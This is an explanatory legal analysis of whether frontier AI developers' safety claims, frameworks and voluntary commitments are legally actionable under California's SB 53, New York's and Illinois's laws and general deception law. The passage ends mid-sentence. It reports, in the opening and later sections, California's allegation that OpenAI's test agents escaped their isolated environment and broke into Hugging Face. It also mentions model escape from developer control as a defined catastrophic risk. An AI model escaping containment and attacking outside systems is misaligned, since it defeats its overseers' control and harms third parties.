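# Whether past gaps between AI developers' safety claims and their conduct would be legally actionable

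## Safety claims, conduct and the legal question

California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI assured the public it tested its AI models under strict controls and constant oversight (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs of escape.

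OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself, and nobody disputes that it happened. The dispute is partly about OpenAI's promises on safety and security, which the state calls deceptive, according to the Associated Press report *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations, as IBTimes UK noted in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

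People and companies often break their word without breaking the law. Whether a company commits a legal wrong when it fails to do what it said about safety depends on what it said, to whom, and what was true when it said it.

### What developers publish, and for whom

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several publish a safety framework, a document listing the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve cover safeguards for released models, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

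The wording of these frameworks matters most for legal purposes, and it varies a good deal. OpenAI writes that it does not deploy models above its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks, a statement its conduct could conceivably contradict. xAI lists thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", and it is hard to think of any conduct that would contradict that wording.

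Developers also publish model safety documentation, usually called a "system card" or "model card", which is released with a model and covers its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, such a card can satisfy the duty to publish a transparency report if it contains the required information, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Other claims include pledges of future effort, such as computing power for safety research, and looser statements about testing in blog posts and interviews.

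The audience for a safety claim matters because different laws protect different audiences. Users are one audience. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI deceived the state's residents about the dangers of ChatGPT. Business customers read a system card before they build on a model, and investors, whom securities law protects, may read the same card as a sign of legal risk. A pledge of computing power describes working conditions to a researcher with a job offer. Companies also address governments. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published outlines of their safety policies for the first AI Safety Summit in Britain, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. A single web page can reach all of these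 people, which makes it difficult to say afterwards whom the company was addressing.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

AI developers made their best-known safety promises to governments. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments from seven companies. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024.

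The sixth commitment concerns public reporting. In the text of July 2023, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies commit to publish reports for all significant new public model releases "within scope". The reports should include:

- the safety evaluations the company ran, including those for dangerous capabilities so far as it can responsibly disclose them;
- limitations that bear on how people should use the model;
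- effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

The text contains no deadline and no definition of "significant". Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, which they illustrate with examples including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore release a strong model that did not surpass that frontier without having to report on it. In September the White House changed the threshold to the company's own most advanced model, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. The same release might be covered by one version and not the other, so anyone alleging a breach would first have to establish which version the company had accepted.

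The companies also said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. It is unclear whether a single state's statute would end commitments made to the federal government.

The second set of promises dates from 21 May 2024, when Britain and South Korea hosted an AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories. Nine had already made promises to the White House: all seven companies from the July 2023 round, plus Cohere and IBM. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, Zhipu.ai, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Four more organisations have joined since, by METR's count.

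In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories' main promise was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. They undertook to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. They also affirmed the practice of public reporting on capabilities and limitations. Their approaches "may evolve", provided that they publicly explain the changes and the reasons. Rewriting a framework therefore does not breach the Seoul text unless the signatory fails to give that explanation.

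METR's list of December 2025 gives a rough idea of compliance. Ten of the original sixteen signatories appear on it, but IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai do not, about ten months after the deadline. Absence from the list does not necessarily mean that a company broke its promises. Some of the six may have published something that METR does not count, and the promises cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that builds none could argue that it owed no framework.

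Neither set of commitments is enforceable in itself. Both texts describe the commitments as voluntary, the signatories accepted no penalty for falling short, and the governments gave them nothing in return that would make the exchange look like a contract. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) told clients that binding requirements would take time to arrive and that the commitments meanwhile offered "some measure of accountability". But a company can still mislead people by saying it keeps a voluntary commitment when it does not, and the law on deceptive statements applies even to statements a company did not have to make.

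A record of poor compliance does not by itself establish a legal claim. Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken verbatim from the commitments, using what each company had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple, which had signed about five months before that cutoff, lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy), the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

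A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may still have acted, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence. The scores are therefore good evidence of how transparent the companies were, but very weak evidence of whether anyone made a false statement. The researchers also had to write their own criteria because the commitments as drafted gave no way to decide whether a company had fulfilled them, and a plaintiff would face the same problem.

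### Five kinds of gap

The episodes that critics cite differ in what a claimant would have to prove.

The standard example of a company failing to keep a pledge is OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's long-term safety team, left in 2024 and accused the company of letting safety "take a back seat to shiny products" (Nolan, 2025, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*). His remark is an insider's judgement about priorities, whereas a court would want to know what OpenAI intended when it made the promise.

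Sometimes a company releases a model and publishes its safety documentation weeks later, or never. The delay or omission is hard to call a false statement unless the company had earlier told people to expect a report.

A developer may replace its safety framework with a new one, often weaker in some respect. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The old framework's statements may have been true while it was in force.

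Sometimes a developer appears to act against a safety framework that is still in force and published on its website. The disputed case is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cyber capability. Whether a developer actually broke its framework is open to dispute, because the developer wrote the rules and will have its own reading of them.

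One kind of gap is an **untrue description of current safeguards**, where a company tells people that a protection exists or works when it doesn't. The California suit alleges a gap of this kind. This kind is the easiest to fit into existing law, because a court can check a statement of present fact against logs and testimony.

One episode can involve more than one of these. For example, a developer that ignores its framework while telling customers it complies has also misdescribed its current safeguards.

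### Falsity, materiality and good faith

Three ideas recur in nearly every law that might apply. Suppose a man selling a used car tells the buyer, "I had the brakes checked last month."

*Falsity* means that the statement was untrue or misleading when the seller made it. It was untrue if nobody had checked the brakes, and misleading if a mechanic had checked them and told him to replace them. In the second case, he left out the mechanic's advice and so gave the impression that the brakes were sound. If the brakes were sound when checked and failed a week after the sale, the statement was still true.

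Promises need to be considered separately. If the seller says he will drop off the spare key on Friday and forgets, he has broken his word but said nothing false. If he had already thrown the key away when he promised, he lied about his intention, which is known in law as promissory fraud.

A statement is *material* if it was important enough to affect the decisions of its audience. A false statement about a car's brakes would matter to a buyer, but a false remark that the previous owner was a dentist probably wouldn't.

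*Good faith* is about the seller's state of mind. If his brother had borrowed the car, said he had taken it to the garage, and produced a convincing forged receipt, the seller would have been honest and had good reason to believe his claim. If he had just assumed that his brother had seen to it, he would have been honest but careless. SB 53's exception covers only statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so the careless seller would not qualify. A California State Assembly analysis lists this limit on the ban among the amendments to the bill. Much general deception law has no such exception and holds even the seller with the receipt responsible. In a large company, the person who writes a reassuring statement often hasn't seen the test logs, so I expect reasonableness to be harder to show than good faith.

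### When it happened, and which law applied

The table gives the main episodes and the dates of the three state laws on frontier AI. California's governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with an act that takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026), though its framework and audit duties start later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). New York's RAISE Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The April 2024 entry comes from Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), which cites reporting by Politico.

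| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | OpenAI promises computing power for safety research; Leike leaves the following year | Pledge allegedly not kept |
| April 2024 | Three of four developers reportedly have yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute agreed access to models before release | Pledge reportedly not kept |
| Spring 2025 | Google and OpenAI draw criticism over late or absent documentation for new models | Document late or missing |
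| By December 2025 | OpenAI's framework is in its second version, Google DeepMind's in its third | Framework rewritten |
| **1 January 2026** | **SB 53 takes effect in California** | **Law** |
| February 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex | Framework allegedly not followed |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Framework rewritten |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face; California sues in November | Safeguards allegedly misdescribed |
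| **1 January 2027** | **New York's and Illinois's laws take effect** | **Law** |

All of these episodes precede the New York and Illinois laws, and more than half also precede SB 53. Courts generally presume that a new statute does not apply to earlier conduct. Each episode therefore raises two separate questions, whether it was actionable under the law at the time and whether it would be if a developer did the same thing now.

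Whether a gap between claims and conduct is actionable can depend on when it occurred. Before 2026, a claimant had to rely on general deception law to challenge a developer that ignored its own voluntary framework. SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about that compliance. A broken pledge of computing power may be no easier to challenge today than in 2023, since such a pledge need not mention catastrophic risk or a framework. If a developer posted a statement on its site in 2024 and left it there through 2026, a court would have to decide whether the company was still making the statement after SB 53 took effect.

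## What the frontier AI laws forbid developers to say

California's SB 53 contains two bans on false or misleading statements. The first applies to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about its management of that risk. The second applies only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer also may not make such a statement about its "implementation of, or compliance with" its own safety framework. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* has the same wording.

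Both bans apply regardless of where the developer makes a statement or who hears it, so they cover system cards, interviews, social media posts and letters to legislators. Neither law's text requires the state to prove that anyone believed the statement or lost money because of it. Large developers must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and a misleading summary would count as a misleading statement even though the public never sees it.

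SB 53 prohibits misleading statements, including half-truths, but has no general ban on silence. A developer misleads its readers if it writes that outside experts tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, but leaves out that the experts got past the safeguards in an afternoon. If it never mentions the experts, the state would have to identify a duty to publish that the developer had breached.

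### Which risks count

The definition of catastrophic risk does much of the narrowing. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
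- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The ban therefore doesn't cover most of what people complain about in AI products. A company that lies about how its chatbot treats teenagers, how often it gives wrong medical advice or whether it is biased has not made a statement about catastrophic risk. Thousands of small frauds committed with a model's help don't count as a catastrophic risk either, because the harm has to come from a single incident. The legislature also excluded information already available elsewhere in substantially similar form, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

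The figures of 50 people and $1 billion refer to harm that might happen, so a developer can break the ban with a false statement about its safeguards even if its models have never hurt anyone. It also can't avoid the ban by arguing that its models are harmless and that its statement therefore didn't concern catastrophic risk, because "our model poses no catastrophic risk" is a statement about catastrophic risk.

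Cybersecurity is harder to classify. The definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it arguably excludes attacks by a hacker who directs a model step by step. A company's safety framework may well include safeguards against such a hacker, and the company might falsely claim to have applied them. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so the company could argue that its rules on human hackers are not legally part of its framework, and that its claim was therefore not a false statement about compliance with it. The state would answer that the company published a single document and told everyone it complied with it. I think the state has the stronger argument, but the text of the law doesn't settle the question, which could matter for the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex.

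### The good-faith exception

Both bans exempt a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions. The car seller who just assumed that his brother had seen to the brakes was honest, but his statement was not reasonable. An executive who thinks he is lying does not speak in good faith, even if all the records in front of him support what he says. If those records turn out to be wrong, his statement was false, and the exception does not cover it even though it was perhaps reasonable.

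Whether a claim is reasonable depends partly on how strong it is. After two days of testing, a developer could easily defend saying "we found no way around the safeguards in two days of testing." It would have difficulty defending "nobody can get around the safeguards," even if it sincerely believed that. This gives developers a reason to report what they actually did, which is probably what the legislature would want, but also a reason to hedge their claims until they are uninformative.

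SB 53's false-statement provision does not specify who has to prove good faith and reasonableness, which could decide a close case. The same act does assign the burden of proof in whistleblower cases. If a whistleblower shows that a protected disclosure contributed to her punishment, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Courts commonly expect whoever relies on an exception to prove that it applies, which would put the burden for the false-statement provision on the developer.

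The legislative history supports two readings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing on 11 September 2025, describes the change in one place as "exempting" certain statements. Elsewhere it treats honest and reasonable statements as not "materially false or misleading" at all. Under the second reading, the state might have to disprove good faith as part of its own case. The enacted wording looks more like an exemption.

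The exception was a late addition to the bill. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) outlined that August's version, which already prohibited false statements. The committee's September analysis lists the exception and a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless amended. The committee does not record which of them, if any, asked for the exception.

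For a company just over the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. The cap applies to each violation, so the total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. SB 53 has no rule for counting them, and ten interviews repeating the same false claim could be ten violations or one.

SB 53 bans all frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that breaks the ban faces no penalty under the act. The state could still turn to general deception law, because the legislature preserved remedies under other laws.

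### False statements and broken frameworks

A large developer can incur a penalty under SB 53 in four independent ways: failing to publish or send a required document in proper form, making a forbidden statement, failing to report a serious safety incident, or failing to comply with its own framework.

If a developer skips a test that its framework requires and never claims otherwise, it has breached the framework without making a false statement. A developer with a vague framework can also lie about how it manages catastrophic risks without breaching the framework. For example, a company whose framework provides only that it "may" use outside testers could use none, then tell a newspaper that outside testers examined its latest model for catastrophic risks.

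The good-faith exception applies only to statements. A developer that sincerely and reasonably, but wrongly, believed it was following its framework has a defence to a charge of making a false statement but no equivalent defence to a charge of noncompliance. An attorney general with proof of a skipped test would therefore find noncompliance easier to establish, because the state would not have to show that a statement was material or argue about what anyone believed. The false-statement ban is most useful to the state where the framework is too loose to violate or does not cover the conduct in question.

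One objection is that such a ban encourages companies to say less. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the risk of liability gives AI companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, and that silence in interviews and on their websites is probably safest. The worry seems right for interviews, but it is weaker for official documents because a large developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps the developer took under its framework. Smaller frontier developers can stay silent about catastrophic risk, since their reports need only cover basic matters such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses.

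### New York's two versions

New York's RAISE Act has had two different bans on false statements. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the version that became law in December 2025. Under that version, a large developer could not "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or regarding the documents the act required. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for each later one, and could ask a court for an injunction.

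The legislature replaced that version before most of its duties could have any effect. The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, repeals the whole article and substitutes one modelled closely on SB 53. The new ban, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), drops the words "knowingly" and "omissions". It matches California's ban almost word for word and has the same exception.

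The amendment cut the penalties to a tenth of their former size but widened the ban in some respects. A developer that made a false statement honestly but carelessly was safe under the original wording, because it did not know the statement was false, but under the amended wording it is liable unless it also acted reasonably. The amended ban also covers interviews and blog posts, whereas the original covered only statements in or about required documents. It binds smaller frontier developers too, although, as in California, only large ones face penalties.

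The original ban was stricter on omissions. A developer that knowingly left a failed test out of a required document could have violated it even if nothing in the document was misleading. Under the amended ban, the omission must make a statement misleading, or the state must argue that the document was incomplete. The original ban also prohibited false statements whether or not they were material, because "materially" modified only "misleading". The amended ban puts "materially" before "false", so false statements must now be material to violate it.

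New York requires somewhat more detail than California. A developer's framework in New York must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" matters such as testing and mitigation, while one in California need only describe how the developer "approaches" them. A more specific framework makes it easier to check a developer's claim that it followed the framework.

The original version of the RAISE Act may briefly have been in force, though few lawsuits are likely to depend on that period. It was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law, which Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists as 19 March 2026. Digital Policy Alert's separate entry for the amendment, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, dates its adoption to 27 March. If both dates are right, the ban on knowingly making false statements or omissions was in force for eight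 days, unless a court held that the amendment had voided it from the start.

### Illinois and its auditors

The third law, Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, repeats both of California's bans. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes the exception for honest and reasonable statements as a limited "safe harbor". The maximum penalties are the same as New York's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

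| | California | New York, original | New York, amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any statement about catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with a framework | Statements in or about documents the act required | As in California | As in California |
| Honest but careless speaker | Liable | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
| Omissions | Only if they make a statement misleading | Covered if the developer knew | As in California | As in California |
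| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 19 March 2026, before amendment | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the bill emerged from the Senate, would require large developers to have and follow a framework from 1 January 2028. Its ban on false statements has no separate start date, so for a year Illinois would forbid a large developer to misdescribe its compliance with a framework that the state does not yet require. The ban would still have some effect during that year, because large developers already have a framework under SB 53.

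Illinois differs most in how a false statement might be discovered. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance. The Senate text gives the auditor access to unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and requires a report on any material deviations. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer complies with its own framework. California's drafters had planned to require independent audits from 2030, but dropped them in the same round of amendments that produced the good-faith exception.

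Audits would also affect whether a company qualifies for the exception. A company that repeats a claim of compliance after its auditor has reported a deviation will struggle to argue that the claim was reasonable. A clean audit should help a company whose claim later proves false, provided it hid nothing from the auditor.

### Earlier statements and old web pages

None of the three laws has a clause applying its ban to statements made before it took effect. In each, a developer "shall not make" a forbidden statement, which is an instruction about future conduct. SB 53 therefore does not cover a false claim made in a 2024 interview, and the New York and Illinois laws do not cover one made in a November 2026 interview, although SB 53 may.

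The three laws are harder to apply to old web pages that stay online, because they contain no rule on whether the company is still "making" the statements on those pages.

The wording favours the developer, because people ordinarily make a statement at a particular moment, and the exception uses the past tense, covering a statement that "was made" in good faith. New York's legislators also showed that they could write a continuing duty. They required large developers to file a disclosure statement identifying their owners and contacts, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to correct false information in it. The ban on false statements about risk has no daily penalty or duty to correct. Defamation law offers a rough parallel, since American courts generally treat a web page as published once, when it first goes up, even if people keep reading it for years.

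But the state could argue that a company makes a present-tense claim, such as "we follow our safety framework", for as long as it displays it. Someone who reads that sentence in 2026 would take it to describe the company's conduct in 2026, and the company could take the page down in minutes. The California legislature wrote that it wanted the public to have "timely and accurate information", and it directed that SB 53 "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". A court following that instruction could accept the state's argument.

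The developer seems to have the clearly stronger argument when the claim is dated and historical, such as a 2024 post reporting that the company had tested a model that spring. Either side could win on an undated claim in the present tense. The question may also arise less often than expected, because a large developer has to review its framework at least once a year and publish a transparency report with every new frontier model. If it repeats the old claim in one of those documents, or updates the old page and leaves the claim in place, the state has a new statement to rely on. Linking to the old page from a new system card might also count as a new statement.

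### An example: the skipped test

Suppose a large developer's framework requires it to test every new model before release for the ability to help make a biological weapon. The testing team falls behind and skips the test for one model, which the company releases in June 2026. In July an employee named Dana writes on the company's website, "We follow our safety framework for every model we release." That statement is false and, we assume for now, material. Whether it breaks SB 53 depends largely on what Dana knew.

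If Dana knew that the team had skipped the test, she did not write the sentence in good faith, so the exception does not apply and the company is liable.

Now suppose that Dana knew nothing about it. She had read the framework and assumed, without asking anyone, that her colleagues followed it. She was honest, but a company making an unqualified claim about every model ought to check, and asking the testing team would have taken one email. The company would probably lose here too. It would have had a much better chance under New York's original wording, because Dana did not know that the sentence was false and the page may not have been about a required document.

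Suppose instead that Dana did ask, and that the head of testing sent her a signed record showing the test as complete. Dana was honest and had good reason to believe what she wrote. But the ban applies to the developer, a company that employs both Dana and the head of testing. Courts often treat a company as knowing what its employees learn on the job. If a court did so here, the company would have known that Dana's statement was false, and the exception would not apply. If the court looked only at Dana, who made the statement, the exception might apply.

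SB 53 does not resolve this, but a court might focus on whether the company had a sensible way of checking its claims. The law requires a framework to describe governance practices that ensure it is implemented. A company that lets one manager certify his own team's tests, with no second check, would have difficulty showing that it reasonably relied on him.

Fourth, Dana may have known about the skipped test but honestly thought the framework allowed it because a nearly identical model had already passed. If the framework can fairly be read that way, her sentence may not be false. If the reading is wrong but sensible, and a lawyer checked it before publication, the exception has a good chance of applying. The exception is unlikely to apply if someone invented the reading after a journalist called.

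In the final variation, the page goes up in May, before the release. Dana's sentence was true when she wrote it, because every earlier model had passed its tests. It became false in June, when the company released the untested model and left the page unchanged. The company then made a false statement only if leaving a page online counts as making the statement. Even if it does, the company could argue that Dana wrote the sentence honestly and reasonably in May. The state would have to persuade the court to judge good faith by what the company knew in June.

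In every one of these versions, the company also failed to comply with its framework by skipping the test. It faces a penalty of up to $1 million for that failure, whatever Dana knew. If the page had included the words "except for the June model, which we have not yet tested", there would have been no false statement, but the company would still have broken its framework.

### Enforcement as of December 2026

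No court is known to have applied any of these bans. Only California's SB 53 is in force; the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and only the attorneys general of New York and Illinois can enforce those states' laws. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) expressly rules out private lawsuits under the New York act. A customer who relied on a false safety claim would have to sue under some other law.

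The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) and CBS News report that California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI alleges public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law, the state's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither account mentions a claim under SB 53, but the complaint could still draw on the act because an "unlawful" practice can include a breach of another statute.

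The available remedies may be one reason to prefer the older laws. According to the Associated Press, California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. SB 53 offers only a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and its penalty clause does not mention injunctions.

The dispute also shows how much an attorney general depends on the company for evidence. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. The state alleges that OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and published a detailed technical report on the incident. To argue that a false safety statement was unreasonable, the state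 would need internal records showing who had been told what, and when.

The attorney general may also learn of violations from employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they tell the attorney general, with reasonable cause, that their employer has violated the act. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes the attorney general's plans to build expertise by hiring an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

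*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that California is still settling basic questions about how the law will work, including how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must report each year on what covered employees have disclosed. The reports will contain only anonymized, aggregated information, so a reader may learn that employees have accused developers of breaking the law without learning which developers.

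## What general deception law requires

For the episodes before 2026, a claimant could rely on several older laws. They protect different people and offer different remedies, but they differ most in what the company must have known when it made the statement.

In the earlier example, Dana wrote that her company follows its safety framework for every model, but her colleagues had skipped a test. She may have known about the skipped test, assumed the company had followed the framework, or relied on a signed record that was wrong. Under some laws her company is liable in all three cases, and under others probably only if she knew.

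### Section 5 of the FTC Act

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. In its *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) explained that a deception case has three parts:

- a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers;
- it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances;
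- it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do about a product.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company actually deceived anyone. It looks at the overall impression a claim gives, so an accurate sentence in the small print may not correct a false headline. If reasonable people could take a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. A developer that defends a claim by pointing to its own reading of its framework would therefore have to show that the other reading was unreasonable, not just that its own was possible.

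The FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would interpret it. An engineer who reads system cards probably knows that "High" capability is a defined term, but a parent who sees an advertisement probably doesn't.

The FTC generally ignores exaggeration that ordinary people don't take seriously. That would include "the world's most thoughtful AI company", but not "outside experts test every model before release". Opinions can be deceptive if the speaker doesn't hold them or misrepresents the basis for them. For example, "we believe our safeguards are sufficient" can be deceptive if the people who wrote it believed the opposite.

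The FTC also lists failure to perform promised services among deceptive practices, but its discussion of that category concerns services promised under a warranty or by contract. A public pledge that nobody paid for doesn't obviously fit the category.

None of the three parts concerns what the company knew or intended. If Dana's sentence was material to customers, her company would have broken section 5 in all three cases, including the one where she had a signed record.

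Only the FTC can enforce section 5. It can issue an order through its own proceedings or ask a federal court to stop a violation, and it need not prove that consumers were actually injured, as Fair (2019) notes in an outline for lawyers. Getting money is much harder. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that the FTC cannot use its power to seek an injunction to make a company repay its customers. To obtain repayment for ordinary deception, the FTC must first win a final order in its own proceedings, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A first violation of section 5 usually carries no civil penalty.

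Breaking an FTC order does carry penalties, now above $50,000 per violation. In 2012, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about privacy, without paying anything. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had broken the resulting order.

### California's two statutes

California has a broad statute, the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), and a narrower one, the False Advertising Law. Both were at issue in *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002), a California Supreme Court case about Nike's public defence of its factories. A claimant who alleges misleading promotion under either statute must show that "members of the public are likely to be deceived". Even a true statement can violate these laws if it tends to mislead.

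The UCL requires nothing more about the company's state of mind, but the False Advertising Law applies only to statements made to sell goods or services that the company knew, or would have known with reasonable care, were untrue or misleading. The Dana who assumed that her colleagues had run the test would probably lose under both statutes. The Dana with the signed record might protect her company from liability under the False Advertising Law, if the court looked only at what she knew, but not under the UCL.

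The attorney general, district attorneys and some city attorneys can sue under both laws. Until 2004, any private person could also sue on behalf of the public, as Marc Kasky did in his case against Nike. That year California voters passed Proposition 64, which requires a private claimant to have lost money or property because of the violation. A subscriber who would not have paid for a chatbot had she known the truth about its safeguards could qualify. A user of the free version would have difficulty qualifying, and someone who was alarmed but lost no money or property would have no claim.

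A private claimant who wins can get an injunction and restitution (the return of money the company took), but not damages for other harm. Public prosecutors can also collect penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. At that rate, 400 violations would match SB 53's cap of $1 million, and courts may count one misleading statement as many violations. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge counted hundreds of thousands of violations.

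In 2002 the California Supreme Court noted that a private person could use the UCL's ban on "unlawful" practices to enforce another statute, even one that gave private people no right to sue. A customer who lost money because of a statement that broke SB 53 might therefore have a claim under the UCL. The developer would reply that the legislature meant to leave SB 53 to the attorney general. The act reserves its penalties to him, but the customer could at least argue that it doesn't reserve every lawsuit about a breach.

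### Other states' consumer laws

Every state has a consumer protection act, and many follow the FTC Act closely. Most do not require proof that the company meant to deceive anyone. In New York, a claimant must show that the conduct was aimed at consumers, was materially misleading and caused an injury. In Illinois, the company must have intended people to rely on its statement but need not have known it was false. Florida allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

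These acts can be more useful to customers than California's two statutes because many of them provide damages. They also increase the number of parties that could sue a developer with users in every state. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI together in October 2026 over alleged violations of consumer protection law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

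### Fraud and securities fraud

Common-law fraud, the version that judges developed without a statute, is much harder to prove. The claimant must show that:

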